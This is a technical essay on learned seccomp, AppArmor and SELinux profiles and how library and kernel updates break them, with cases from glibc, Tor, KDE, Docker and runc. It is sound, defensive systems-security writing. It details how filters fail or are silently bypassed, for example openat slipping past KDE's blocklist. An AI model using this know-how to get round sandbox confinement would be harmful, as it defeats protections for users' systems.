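# Learned confinement profiles that break after software updates

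## What a learned profile records and how an update falls outside it

A confinement profile is an allowlist of the operations that a program may perform on the computer it runs on. The operating system refuses any operation not on the list, so an attacker who takes over the program gets little more than the program's own permissions. Writing a profile by hand takes close knowledge of the program. Several tools instead let an administrator run the program, record what it does and turn the record into a list of permitted operations, called a learned profile.

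The record describes one version of a program, running with one set of libraries on one kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and the files). All of these change. After an update, the profile may block legitimate actions by the new version, or keep permitting actions that the program no longer takes. Blocked actions usually show up as a broken service, but leftover permissions tend to stay because they break nothing.

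### From program to kernel

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the kernel to open a file, send data over a network or start another process. It asks for these by making a system call, which is a numbered request to the kernel. *Timeloops* (Pancholi, Kellas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on learning filters for cloud services, counts about 350 system calls in version 5 of Linux.

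Most programs don't issue these requests directly. They call a "wrapper" function in a library, which on most Linux systems is the C library glibc, and the wrapper issues the request. According to the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)*, many wrappers do little more than copy the arguments into processor registers and return the result. Some do more. For example, truncate(), which shortens a file, checks which of two related system calls the kernel provides and picks one. A wrapper may also make a system call with a different name. In the examples in *seccomp(2)*, another manual page, fork() calls clone and exit() calls exit_group. The system call a wrapper makes can also differ between processor architectures and between versions of glibc.

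Other libraries may sit between an application and the C library. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) describes an application that calls a library function, which calls open() in the C library, which issues the system call. The application's developer sees only the first of these calls in the source code, while a system call recorder captures the last.

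### Three ways to confine a process

A seccomp filter is a small program in the Linux kernel that runs at each system call a process makes and allows or forbids the call. It receives the number of the call, an identifier for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction and up to six arguments. It cannot read the data that a pointer refers to, as Canella and colleagues note. A file name reaches the kernel as a pointer, so a filter can stop a process from opening files but cannot distinguish a password file from a log file. The filter's author chooses how the kernel responds to a forbidden call. It can return an error number, kill the process or respond in a few other ways, including letting the call through and logging it. Child processes inherit the filter, and the process can add stricter filters later but cannot loosen existing ones.

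The *seccomp(2)* manual page strongly recommends an allowlist over a list of forbidden calls, because somebody would have to extend the forbidden list whenever the kernel gained a dangerous call. That seems right for security, but somebody also has to extend an allowlist whenever a harmless program starts to use a call that isn't on it.

AppArmor, a second confinement system in the Linux kernel, works with file paths. Debian's *AppArmor* manual page describes the system's model as binding access rights to programs rather than to users. A program's profile lists paths, the access permitted to each, such as reading or executing, and any special privileges. When the kernel refuses an access, it logs the profile, the path and the requested permission. In one of the manual page's sample records, a confined shell tries to execute /bin/uname and fails.

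SELinux, a third system, attaches a label to every process and file, and its rules grant access between labels. The most important part of a label is the type. In the standard example from Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*, the Apache web server runs with the type httpd_t, and a rule allows it to access files in its web directory, which have the type httpd_sys_content_t. No rule allows httpd_t to access tmp_t, the type of files in /tmp, so a hijacked Apache cannot access those files.

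Which updates break a profile depends on what the confinement mechanism checks. If a package moves its data to a new directory, an AppArmor rule that names the old path no longer matches. Under SELinux, the outcome depends on how the files are labeled in the new directory. A seccomp filter is unaffected because the program makes the same system calls as before.

### Run, record, generalise, enforce

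Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, carried out the whole learning cycle for seccomp on eight popular Docker containers, including the web server Nginx and the database MySQL. A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine, and Docker is a widely used system for running containers. The researchers ran test workloads on each container while a monitoring tool logged every system call. They then turned the set of call names in the log into an allowlist and restarted the container with that list in force. The roughly 5.34 million recorded calls contained between 66 and 105 different names per container, and no new names appeared after the first two minutes.

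AppArmor has the cycle built in. In its "complain" mode, the kernel lets everything through and logs whatever the profile does not cover. According to Debian, a user of the tool aa-genprof exercises the program in another window, has the tool scan the log, decides on each suggested rule, and repeats this until no violations appear. The tool then switches the profile to enforcement. SELinux has a comparable "permissive" mode, and *audit2allow* generates rules from its log of denials. But distributors ship a ready-made SELinux policy, so the rules an administrator generates this way usually add to that policy.

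Wan and colleagues generalised their profiles by keeping only the names of the calls, so a call that the container once made with harmless arguments is then allowed with any arguments. In AppArmor, the user decides how far to widen a path. With Arch Linux's *aa-logprof*, pressing a key three times widens the path of one image file from /usr/share/themes/foo/bar/baz.gif to /usr/share/themes/**, which covers everything below that directory. The wider profile still works after an update that adds a theme, but it also gives a program that needed one image access to the whole tree.

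In SELinux, a rule learned from access to one file can cover many others because it applies to every file with the same label. SUSE's *Understanding SELinux Basics* (2026) reproduces a denial in which a web server of type httpd_t tried to read the attributes of one page in a custom directory, where files had the general type var_t. A rule made mechanically from that record would let the web server read the attributes of every var_t file on the machine. SUSE suggests giving the directory a better label instead.

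All of this assumes that the program does nothing harmful during the recording. Complain mode gives no protection, and Debian warns that in a hostile environment the profile may end up allowing bad behaviour as if the program needed it.

### False denials and surplus permissions

A little set notation makes the effect of an update precise. Let L be the learned set, everything the profile permits after generalising. Let B(v) be everything that version v of the program legitimately does. For seccomp the members of these sets are system calls; for AppArmor they are pairs of a path and a kind of access; for SELinux they are combinations of two types, a class of object and a permission. After an update from version v to version v+1:

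- False denials, refusals of legitimate behaviour that the profile does not list, come from B(v+1) − L.
- Surplus permissions, which stay in the profile although the current version no longer needs them, are L − B(v+1).

In this constructed example, which omits startup calls, a small program copies a log file into an archive. Version 1 opens both files (openat), copies the data (read, write), closes the files (close), gives the copy its final name (rename) and exits (exit_group). If the disk fills up halfway, it deletes the partial copy (unlink). The administrator records a few ordinary runs in which the disk never fills up, so L contains the first six calls but not unlink.

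In version 2, the developer adds a call to fsync, which forces the data onto the disk before the program renames the copy, and switches to renameat2, a newer rename call that can refuse to overwrite an existing archive.

| System call | In L | In B(1) | In B(2) | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openat, read, write, close, exit_group | yes | yes | yes | works |
| rename | yes | yes | no | surplus permission |
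| fsync | no | no | yes | false denial |
| renameat2 | no | no | yes | false denial |
| unlink | no | yes | yes | false denial, older than the update |

If the filter kills the process on a violation, version 2 always terminates at fsync, and the administrator finds out the same day. If the filter returns an error instead, a program that checks for errors stops and reports it. A program that ignores the failed fsync goes on to call renameat2, which also fails, leaving a complete copy under a temporary name. The absence of unlink from the profile has no effect until the disk fills up, possibly months later, and whoever investigates will be tempted to blame the update.

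Refusing renameat2 adds very little security, because the process can still call rename. Canella and colleagues compiled a table of such near-equivalents, which pairs accept with accept4 and epoll_create with epoll_create1, among others. An update that switches from one call in a pair to the other hardly changes what the program can do to the system, but a filter that checks call numbers treats the two as different calls.

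Some false denials never cause a visible failure. In a 2017 mailing list exchange (Sourceware, 2017), one developer warned that filters can push a process onto older interfaces with known problems. The developer's example was a program that cannot call getrandom, so it reads random numbers from /dev/urandom without waiting for the kernel to initialise its random number pool. The program keeps running, possibly with weaker random numbers. The exchange led to the caveats now in *seccomp(2)*, including one that such bugs are hard to find in testing when they are in rarely used code.

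Nobody can read B(v) off a log either, because a denial record documents an attempt, and an updated program and a hijacked one can leave the same record. SUSE's rule of thumb is that denials during the first set-up or after an upgrade are usually easy to fix, while denials from a workload that has run for a while may point to an intrusion. This is sensible advice, but it would lead an administrator to allow an attack that coincided with an upgrade.

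### Why the record is incomplete from the start

The missing unlink in the example illustrates what Wan and colleagues call the fundamental limitation of dynamic analysis, which observes a program while it runs. The analysis is incomplete because a behaviour that has not occurred so far may still occur later. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, errs the other way and permits calls that the program never makes. Wan and colleagues present the incompleteness of dynamic analysis as an advantage, since the sandbox guarantees that what the tests did not trigger cannot happen in production. That is true, but the same guarantee produces a false denial when the program legitimately needs something the tests did not trigger.

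Their own check for false denials came out clean. They ran 30 use cases against the eight learned profiles and the filters blocked nothing. I would be wrong to lean on that number as evidence about updates, however, 

because the recording and the check used the same software versions. The use cases were simple, too. For the web servers they consisted of fetching a page that exists and a page that does not, and for the database Redis they were nine commands that the recorded benchmark had already run. The researchers concede that other usage may give other results.

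Larger test suites help only partly, because they can still leave code unexecuted. Canella and colleagues found that the projects' own tests executed 77% of lines in Redis and in memcached, and 59.3% in the video tool FFmpeg. A profile learned from those tests would miss any system call that occurs only in the remaining lines. The same team ran an Nginx server under a filter for six months and about 100,000 requests without a violation, but that filter came from static analysis. The server was also statically linked, so its libraries were built into its own file and updates to the system's libraries could not affect it.

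### What else the trace depends on

B(v) is shorthand, because a trace depends on more than the program's version. Canella and colleagues examined the utility true, which only exits successfully. It used one system call in a statically linked build, counting from the start of its main function, and twelve in a build that loads its libraries at launch, counting from the launch.

A container's profile can also record system calls made by the software that starts the container. Wan and colleagues recorded 24 system calls for Docker's hello-world container, which prints a message and stops. Docker's start-up process accounted for 22 of them, and the program itself needed only `write` and `exit`. An update to Docker could therefore break this profile even if hello-world stayed the same.

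The kernel version affects which calls a run records because libraries adapt to the kernel. In another hypothetical example, a library function looks up a file's size with statx, a call added in Linux 4.11. If that call fails because the kernel lacks it, the function uses an older call, newfstatat, as a fallback. A run on a new kernel therefore records only statx, while a run on an old kernel records the failed statx call and then newfstatat.

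A profile recorded on the new kernel breaks on the old one. The filter permits statx, but the old kernel doesn't implement it, so the library tries newfstatat, which the filter refuses. A profile recorded on the old kernel works on the new one, where its permission for newfstatat is not needed. A profile recorded with an older library that doesn't support statx lists only newfstatat. When a newer library then calls statx, the result depends on the error number that the filter returns. ENOSYS ("function not implemented") makes the library fall back to newfstatat, but programs usually treat EPERM ("operation not permitted") as final.

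### Docker's default profile

Docker's default seccomp profile is an allowlist that people maintain, not a learned profile. Every container gets it unless the user overrides it. Docker says it disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls and aims for wide compatibility. The maintainers give reasons for what they block, and they keep revising the list. One entry blocks a type of network socket because of CVE-2026-31431, a flaw that let a process inside a container gain privileges through the kernel's cryptographic interface.

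The default filter can still fail in the same way as a learned profile. If a library starts to use a system call that the maintainers have not yet added, the filter refuses it in every container at once. A profile learned from one program is more exposed to this failure because it is narrower, permitting 66 to 105 calls where the default permits more than 300. It also refuses some 200 long-established calls that the default permits, and an update that begins to use any of them causes a false denial.

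### AI agents and their policies

The same sets describe the permissions of AI agents. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Many agents discover their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server publishes each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. An agent policy is a set of rules for which tool calls the agent may make, and with which arguments. L is the set of tool calls that the policy permits. B depends on both the version of the tools and the model, since two models may make different calls for the same task.

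## glibc 2.26 replaces open with openat

In November 2016 Adhemerval Zanella, a glibc developer, changed the library's open() function to make the system call openat instead of open. The change reached users in 2017 with glibc 2.26. Programs that called open() still got their files, and most users had no way of noticing the change. But seccomp filters with a rule for the open system call stopped working as intended.

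Zanella wanted simpler code. Every architecture that Linux supports has openat, while newer ones such as 64-bit ARM leave out open because openat can do the same job. In *The inherent fragility of seccomp()*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, the kernel developer Arnd Bergmann (arnd, 2017) added that glibc supports kernels only back to a minimum version, then about 3.2. Once every architecture has a call in that version, glibc's developers assume the call works and remove the fallback.

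openat takes one more argument than open, a directory from which to look up relative paths. The constant AT_FDCWD, which equals −100, stands for the current directory, and with that value openat behaves like open.

| System call | Number on x86-64 | First argument | Second argument | Third argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 2 | address of the path | flags (read, write, create) | permissions for a new file |
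| openat | 257 | directory, or −100 | address of the path | flags (read, write, create) |

After the update, when a program calls open(), the filter receives system call number 257 (openat) instead of 2 (open), and the new number doesn't show that the program called open(). A rule that also checks an argument needs a new argument position as well as a new number, because the path and the flags have each moved one place.

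### A false denial or a silent bypass

On 7 November 2017 Michael Kerrisk, the maintainer of the Linux manual pages, sent *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* (Kerrisk, 2017) to libc-alpha, the glibc developers' mailing list. Somebody had shown him that an old program of his, which filtered the open call by number, no longer worked with glibc 2.26, although he had not changed the program. It was only demonstration code, so the damage was trivial, but he asked the developers not to make such changes lightly.

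Kerrisk doesn't say in his mail whether the filter permitted open or forbade it, and the effect of the update depends on which it did. If an allowlist contains open but not openat, the program's next attempt to open a file is falsely denied. A blocklist forbids what it names and permits everything else, so one that names only open lets every openat call through. The program then runs normally and nothing is logged, even though the filter no longer stops it from opening files.

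The screen locker of KDE, a Linux desktop, had a blocklist of this kind. Users can download themes for the locker, and a theme receives every key typed while the screen is locked, including the password. *A sandbox for the screen locker* (Graesslin, 2017) explains that the blocklist was meant to stop a malicious theme from storing or sending the password, so it forbade network connections and opening files for writing. Graesslin had first tried an allowlist but found it impractical because the locker loads too many libraries, including closed-source graphics drivers.

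Eight weeks before Kerrisk's mail, Mills (2017) reported in *kscreenlocker fails SeccompTest with glibc 2.26* that two of the filter's own tests failed on Ubuntu. The tests tried to create a file and to open one for writing, and both attempts succeeded. Another developer, Fabian Vogt, traced the test and saw openat calls getting through the filter. The network tests still passed, so a theme could have written the password to disk but could not have opened a connection to send it. The same day, Vogt added rules for openat and a test that calls open and openat directly. Without the original tests, the problem would probably have gone unnoticed, because the locker itself worked normally.

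KDE later removed the filter. Blocklists can cause false denials too, and KDE's *Drop seccomp sandboxing* says that changes in graphics libraries and drivers broke the locker "again and again". It also calls the early filter useless because any theme could call openat.

### Whose fault was it?

Zanella largely rejected the word "break". In his reply to Kerrisk, he argued that glibc guarantees the behavior of open() but not which system call it uses. The same filter would fail on any new architecture that lacks the open system call. He wrote that anyone who filters system calls needs to know the system well enough to cover all the related ones. He worried that users would begin to expect glibc to use the same system calls in every release.

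Florian Weimer, another participant, wanted such changes "as often as possible", to remind people that filters don't suit the way Linux systems are built. Separate projects develop the kernel, the C library and the applications, each on its own schedule. Weimer contrasted this with OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers keep everything in one source tree, so whoever changes the library can adjust the confinement rules in the same step.

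Nobody in the thread fully defended the opposite view, that filters have made the library's choice of system calls part of its interface. Kerrisk came closest in his first mail, but he soon agreed with most of what Zanella said and maintained only that such changes would surprise people. Two days after his first mail, he added the caveats to *seccomp(2)*, with open() in glibc 2.26 as an example.

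Zanella seems right about what glibc promises, but that doesn't help an administrator much, because the kernel enforces the filter even where the library's documentation leaves the choice of system call open. The profile therefore depends on which call glibc makes, without any agreement that the call will stay the same.

On LWN, sasha (2017) argued in *openat() was available before* that a filter that blocked open but not openat had never provided any security, and that glibc had only revealed the flaw. Another reader replied that the filter was an allowlist that permitted open but not openat, so the program could no longer open files. A third reader still suspected sloppiness and wondered why anyone would permit one call without the other.

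For blocklists, sasha's criticism is correct. Linux gained openat in 2006 and seccomp filters only in 2012, so every filter author could have known about it. Vogt suspected the same of KDE's filter, since code that called openat directly would have passed it under older versions of glibc too. glibc 2.26 extended the bypass to code that called plain open().

This criticism is weaker against an allowlist, which is meant to leave out what the program doesn't use. If an administrator had recorded a program that used only open() under glibc 2.25, the learned profile would have listed open and omitted openat. The profile would have been accurate for that program on that system, but glibc 2.26 would still have broken it.

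The obvious defence is to list whole families of calls, as juliank (2017) did in a filter for the download code of APT, Debian's package manager. *The inherent fragility of seccomp()* describes how he went through all system calls and listed similar ones together. He still expected new calls to break the filter eventually. He proposed automatically checking for calls added to the kernel and returning ENOSYS for unlisted calls so that libraries would use their fallbacks. The ENOSYS proposal later became a separate dispute when containers ran newer versions of glibc.

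A reader called nix thought this unmaintainable for all but the simplest programs, because the libraries a program loads bring in other libraries and plugins. His example was getpid(), which returns the calling process's ID and normally cannot fail. Callers therefore rarely check for an error, and an ENOSYS error would leave them with a meaningless process ID. Almost a year after glibc 2.25, nix found that the time server ntpd's filter still omitted getpid, although the file that set up the filter called the function several times.

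The developer Habets later argued that neither kind of list can work, because a library can change which system calls a function uses at any time. In one of his own programs, the first call to printf(), which prints text, used the system call newfstatat, and later calls did not. When detailed messages were switched on, the program made that first call before activating the filter and ran normally, but when they were off, the first call came after the filter was active and failed. Habets prefers OpenBSD's pledge, which lets a program request a category such as "stdio" and leaves the choice of individual system calls to the system's developers.

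### Two repairs to the Tor sandbox

Tor, which anonymises internet traffic by sending it through a chain of relays, shows what repairing an allowlist involves. Its optional seccomp sandbox has a hand-written allowlist that names the individual files Tor may open. A seccomp filter can't read a file name, so Tor's rules compare the name's memory address with an address fixed when Tor builds the filter.

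Under glibc 2.26, the kernel killed Tor when it tried to open /etc/hosts, the first file it opened after activating the filter. The sandbox had a rule only for open (Tor Project, *sandbox incompatible with glibc 2.26 (openat() not handled for all our files)*). An initial change made Tor check which glibc version it was running with (Mathewson, *Merge branch 'maint-0.3.2'*). Tor then installed a rule for openat on version 2.26 and later, and kept the rule for open on older versions.

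In March, ageisp0lis (2018) reported in bug 25440, *Broken openat syscall in Sandbox mode*, that the kernel was killing Tor on openat again, probably on a system with glibc 2.27. In the same report, intrigeri (2018) described the same failure in a development version of Tails, an operating system built around Tor. In both cases Tor died when it tried to write a file. Mathewson's change probably explains why reading didn't kill it first. Under the new rules, unlisted read-only opens returned an error, while other unlisted opens still killed the process.

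The fault lay in the constant −100. Seccomp compares arguments as unsigned 64-bit numbers, and there are two ways to put −100 into one:

- Extended to the full 64 bits, it becomes 2⁶⁴ − 100 = 18446744073709551516.
- Kept to 32 bits, with zeros in the upper half, it becomes 2³² − 100 = 4294967196.

For openat, the kernel uses only the lower 32 bits of the directory argument, so two numbers that differ only in the upper 32 bits can both mean the current directory. The filter compares all 64 bits and treats the two numbers as different. Tor's rule required the number with 4294967295 in its upper half, but glibc 2.27 supplied the other. In *Sandbox regression in 0.3.4.7-rc*, toralf ran a test program under glibc 2.27, and the kernel killed it at openat because of this mismatch.

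*Fix crash when calling openat with sandbox enabled #25440* (Pinto, 2018) changed one line to convert the constant to an unsigned 32-bit number. Tor's developers closed the bug in August, five months after the report. Within three weeks they had a new report, bug 27315, because the new rule broke Tor on toralf's machine, where the old one had worked. Pinto, posting on the bug tracker as Jigsaw52 (2018), confirmed the cause in *Sandbox regression in 0.3.4.7-rc*.

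Pinto could not at first tell which systems needed which rule. He had toralf print the value of the constant and the sizes of the relevant data types, and they all matched those on his own machine. Jigsaw52 therefore proposed installing both rules. Tor adopted a different solution in July 2020, nearly two years later. *Fix seccomp sandbox rules for openat #27315* (Pinto, 2020) made Tor check the running glibc again and use the 32-bit number only from version 2.27 onwards.

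The table shows what happened when Tor opened a permitted file under each set of rules.

| Tor's rules | glibc 2.25 and older | glibc 2.26 | glibc 2.27 and newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| open only | works | fails | fails |
| open or openat by version, 64-bit −100 | works | works | fails |
| the same, 32-bit −100 (bug 25440) | works | fails | works |
| call and number both by version (bug 27315) | works | works | works |

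Pinto writes in the change log that the fix for bug 25440 broke "previous versions of glibc". Judging by the code for ordinary files, this means only 2.26, since Tor used the open rule for anything older. Tor Project's *Fix for #40020 for 0.3.5* came after the change in the last row, because the sandbox's handling of openat still failed on some versions of glibc.

### One profile per library version

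Tor's own code for opening files hardly changed throughout these changes to glibc. In the earlier set notation, legitimate behaviour is therefore B(v, g), where g is the glibc version, and a profile that is correct for one g can be wrong for the next. A stored profile should include the glibc version it was learned with.

A rule that works on one version of glibc may fail on the next. Mathewson's check tested for glibc "2.26 or later" when 2.26 was the version at hand, and the rule it selected failed on 2.27. A profile that records only the names of calls, like those of Wan and colleagues, would have kept working after the change in 2.27 because it ignores arguments, but it would have broken when 2.26 replaced open with openat.

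The alternative is to permit everything that any known version needs. Permitting both forms of −100 doesn't weaken security, because the kernel treats them alike, so Pinto's proposal to install both rules looks sound. Permitting openat when open is already unrestricted weakens security very little. But nobody can list a call that doesn't exist yet. In his first reply to Kerrisk, Zanella told filter authors to cover openat2 as well, then admitted that there was no such call and he had been thinking of renameat2. Linux 5.6 introduced a real openat2 in 2020, and Ubuntu's maintainers had to add it to the filter lists of systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, according to Launchpad's *This bug was fixed in the package systemd*.

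## Containers under glibc 2.33 and 2.34: faccessat2 and clone3

When glibc 2.26 replaced open with openat in 2017, openat was already eleven years old, so a careful filter author could have listed both. Two glibc releases in 2021 adopted system calls that were newer than many filters. Version 2.33 checks file permissions with faccessat2, added to Linux in 2020, and version 2.34 starts threads with clone3, added in 2019. glibc kept the older calls as fallbacks for kernels that lack the new ones, but it uses them only when the new call returns ENOSYS. In many containers, the filters returned EPERM instead, so the fallback never ran.

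### A new image on an old host

A container image holds a program and its libraries, including glibc, but not a kernel. The host supplies the kernel and the software that builds the system call filter. Docker passes its profile to runc, which sets up the container's processes, and runc uses the libseccomp library to turn system call names into numbers and build the filter. An image's maintainer can switch to a new glibc in an afternoon, while the host may keep the same runc and libseccomp for years.

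Suppose an image with glibc 2.33 runs on such a host, and a program in it needs to know whether it may execute a file:

1. The program calls the glibc function faccessat().
2. glibc makes the system call faccessat2, number 439 on x86-64.
3. The filter has no rule for 439, so it applies its default and returns EPERM.
4. glibc checks whether the error is ENOSYS. It isn't, so glibc passes the failure on to the program.
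5. The program concludes that it may not execute the file.

Without the filter, an old kernel would have returned ENOSYS at the third step, and glibc would have fallen back to the older faccessat call. A new kernel would have checked the file. The image therefore worked on both old and new kernels and failed only when a filter was in place.

### Installed programs that scripts could not find

Early in 2021, Lohoff reported in *test -x fails inside shell scripts in containers* that automatic builds of a Docker image based on the upcoming Ubuntu 21.04 had been failing for three days. The tool apt-key stopped with a message that GnuPG, an encryption program it needs, did not seem to be installed, although the same build had just installed it. These first symptoms did not suggest that seccomp was involved.

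Julian Andres Klode, who as juliank had written the filter for APT, first closed the report as invalid, then saw that GnuPG was installed after all. The shell test `[ -x /usr/bin/gpg ]`, which checks that a file exists and the process may execute it, returned false under glibc 2.33 and true under 2.32. His trace of the failing shell shows faccessat2 returning EPERM. In Lohoff's container, the test returned the wrong result in bash and dash but the right one in mksh and zsh; mksh had looked up the file with newfstatat and never called faccessat2.

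A shell test returns only true or false, so the error number was lost and people saw messages about missing programs.

Fedora users had met the problem some months earlier, because Rawhide, Fedora's development version, picked up the change before the glibc release. Berrangé (2020), in the bug report *glibc*, reported that it broke the automated tests of libvirt, a project for managing virtual machines. Others added that the statistics program R could not find its home directory, and that builds based on autotools, a common set of build scripts, failed because those scripts run `test -x /` to check that their environment is sane.

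Jan Pazdziora described the least noticeable failure in that report, which occurred when he installed systemd while building an image. Systemd's installation script creates a log directory, /var/log/journal, only if a test finds that /var is writable. The test returned false, so the script skipped the directory and the installation continued. By default, systemd keeps its log in memory when that directory is missing, so the problem could go unnoticed until someone looked for an old log.

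Users found several workarounds, each with a drawback. They could start the container with `seccomp=unconfined`, but this fixes one blocked system call by turning off the filter for all of them, and Docker doesn't accept the option when building an image. Martin Pitt, commenting on Lohoff's report, still saw the failure with the filter supposedly off, and nobody there explained why. Berrangé's workaround was to put an older glibc into libvirt's test containers.

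### Why glibc would not accept EPERM

Treating EPERM like ENOSYS would have taken glibc one extra comparison. Florian Weimer, who had welcomed glibc's changes of system calls in 2017 and now had to deal with the consequences, thought this would be wrong. The kernel might return a genuine EPERM for faccessat2, for instance because AppArmor or SELinux had refused the access. If glibc then fell back, it would replace a real refusal with the older method's result, which he called incorrect. The old system call has no flags argument, and glibc can only approximate the effect of some flags.

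Weimer (2020) therefore drafted a probe, in *[RFC] Linux*, to find out where an EPERM came from. After the error, glibc would make the call again with an invalid directory descriptor, and then with an invalid address for the path. If the kernel examines the arguments, it reports a bad descriptor or a bad address. A filter that refuses every faccessat2 call returns EPERM both times, and only then would glibc use the fallback.

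Adhemerval Zanella, whose change to open() had started the earlier trouble, opposed the probe and called it "fragile and hacky". Weimer wasn't pressing for it either. He had posted it untested to show what such code would look like, and he wanted at least reluctant support from kernel developers before going further. He wrote to them that he "would prefer if more of us share the blame".

Weimer had also offered them a text for the kernel's documentation. It explained that the Open Container Initiative, which publishes the specification that runc follows, required filters to return EPERM by default, so every future system call would fail in the same misleading way. The text came with a rule that callers must always be able to make a new call return some error other than EPERM, so that libraries could probe for filters. Weimer's reply to the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2020) records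 that Brauner doubted this rule.

The question came up again in February 2021, when Vorel (2021) proposed a similar probe in *[RFC PATCH] Linux*, which he admitted was "very ugly". Another developer told him that the matter was settled and that container software had to return ENOSYS for unknown system calls. Vorel apologized and withdrew the proposal. He later compared the decision to the habits of musl, a rival C library whose developers, in his view, insist on correctness even when this hurts users.

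I think the maintainers were right about where the fault lay. A probe for faccessat2 would have handled only that call, and each later system call would have needed its own. Weimer also worried that glibc might someday need a new system call to fix a security hole, and that a filter that breaks every new call would interfere with the fix.

But the people this decision hurt controlled neither glibc nor the hosts. In Berrangé's report, Carlos O'Donell of the glibc project advised users to ask their infrastructure providers for updated filters. Bartłomiej Piotrowski found it "hard to swallow" that every provider should install a newer libseccomp on every server. Florian Bezdeka's group had to drop Fedora support for some packages because it could no longer build them. Fedora closed the report in May 2021 as not a bug.

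Some projects were willing to work around the problem. Arch Linux closed its own report, *core/glibc 2.33 prevents Archlinux runing under systemd-nspawn* (2021), as fixed in a revised glibc package within about a week, which suggests a change on the glibc side. In 2024, when statx failed on old versions of Docker, Java's developers first proposed a start-up probe that would call statx with an invalid descriptor and switch to the older stat if the call returned EPERM. The revised code that Burkhalter (2024) reviewed in *Files.readAttributes fails with Operation not permitted on older docker releases* drops the probe and treats EPERM from the real statx call like ENOSYS, which Weimer had thought wrong for glibc. This is easier to defend in Java because it covers one call in one program.

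### The rule that runc adopted

On the container side, nearly everyone agreed that EPERM was the wrong error to return for a system call that the profile's author had never heard of. They disagreed about calls that an author had left out on purpose. The runc issue *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls* distinguishes the two cases, for which existing filters returned the same error. One participant wanted to replace allowlists with lists of forbidden calls, so that new calls would work by default. Others replied that filters could keep refusing unknown calls as long as they returned ENOSYS, as an old kernel without those calls would.

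Nothing in a profile said which calls its author had known. Aleksa Sarai, a runc developer, settled for a guess based on the numbers. Linux hands out system call numbers roughly in order, so a call with a higher number than anything in the profile is probably newer than the profile. His repair, published by cyphar (2021), in the pull request *seccomp* (the name is his account), went into runc on 31 January 2021. It works like this:

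1. runc looks up the number of every call that the profile names. It ignores names that libseccomp doesn't know.
2. The highest of these numbers is M.
3. runc puts a short check in front of the filter. If the number of an incoming call is above M, the check returns ENOSYS.
4. Every other call goes on to the old filter. A listed call follows its rule, and an unlisted one gets the default, normally EPERM.

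The check adds about ten instructions to a filter of roughly 900. runc omits the check when the profile allows calls by default.

The table applies the rule to five constructed cases on x86-64. In each case, the profile also permits older calls, the highest-numbered of which is statx (332).

| Newer calls that the profile permits | M | clone3 (435) | faccessat2 (439) | process_madvise (440) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
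| none | 332 | ENOSYS | ENOSYS | ENOSYS |
| faccessat2 | 439 | EPERM | permitted | ENOSYS |
| process_madvise | 440 | EPERM | EPERM | permitted |
| both | 440 | EPERM | permitted | permitted |
| both, but libseccomp knows neither | 332 | ENOSYS | ENOSYS | ENOSYS |

With the first profile, glibc 2.33 and 2.34 both work, because faccessat2 and clone3 return ENOSYS and glibc falls back to older calls. If someone then adds faccessat2, a harmless call, to the profile, threads stop working under glibc 2.34, because the addition also changes the error returned for clone3.

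A reviewer of the pull request asked about the third case, where a profile lists process_madvise but omits faccessat2. cyphar replied that the EPERM was intentional, because whoever writes an allowlist is supposed to have examined the calls it leaves out, so an unlisted call below M is treated as judged unsafe. He conceded that this was a trap for people writing profiles, but a smaller one than returning EPERM for all future calls.

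That presumption is false for a learned profile, which omits clone3 because the program didn't start a thread during the recording, not because anyone examined the call and rejected it. Relearning can then break fallbacks that used to work. If the new recording contains a single call with a high number, M rises, and every unlisted call between the old M and the new one returns EPERM instead of ENOSYS.

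libseccomp complicates this further, because its age has opposite effects before and after the repair. Weimer (2020), in the bug report *libseccomp*, tested a Docker version whose profile already permitted faccessat2 on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7. Its libseccomp, version 2.3.1, didn't know the name, so the permission never reached the filter and the call got EPERM. The host's kernel had no faccessat2 either. Still, libseccomp had to learn the call's number before the filter could let it through to the kernel, which would then have returned the ENOSYS that glibc needed. When he rebuilt libseccomp from version 2.5.1, the failure went away.

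With the repaired runc, the old libseccomp would have caused no trouble here. Names missing from libseccomp don't count towards M, so faccessat2 lies above M and gets ENOSYS, as in the last row of the table. Updating libseccomp then raises M, which can change the error for other calls from ENOSYS to EPERM even if runc and the profile stay the same.

### Threads that could not start

This is roughly what happened with glibc 2.34. The new version tries clone3 whenever a program starts a thread and uses the older clone only if it gets ENOSYS. In July 2021, days before the release, Weimer asked in a mail headed *RFC* whether glibc should temporarily drop clone3, because users of GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic builds and tests, reported that clone3 always failed with EPERM. That error prevented programs from starting threads, which many need in order to run.

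Sarai answered that runc had solved this months earlier. He said the failure could only return if a profile listed newer calls without clone3, and "Docker doesn't do that". But Docker's profile did, as Weimer showed by pointing to close_range (436) and epoll_pwait2. Both had entered the profile in January through a change that Sarai himself wrote two days before he published the runc repair. Other developers suspected faccessat2, which Docker had added to fix the previous breakage. Daniel Berrangé, who found runc's rule "very hard to understand", wasn't sure of either explanation, because he had got a failing Docker version to work by giving it the newest profile, which the theory didn't predict.

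Docker had fixed the faccessat2 problem by permitting the call, but its developers couldn't permit clone3 without giving up a restriction. Both clone and clone3 take flags, some of which put the new process in its own namespace, with a separate view of the users, the network or other parts of the system. Docker forbids ordinary containers to create namespaces. Its filter can check the flags in clone because they are an argument, but clone3 takes them in a structure in memory that the filter can't read, so the filter would have to allow every flag or none.

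*[20.10 backport] seccomp* (Gravi and Berrangé, 2021) takes a third approach, adding an explicit rule to Docker's default profile that returns ENOSYS for clone3. glibc then calls clone, the filter checks the flags, and the thread starts. Containers with the administrative privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN may use clone3 directly. The rule reached users in Docker 20.10.10, after what one user called a couple of months of problems.

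This rule depended on the platform because Docker's profile stores the error as a number, and ENOSYS is 38 on most architectures but 89 on MIPS. One of the new tests failed when Debian built the package for MIPS, and Docker's developers had to write the rule twice.

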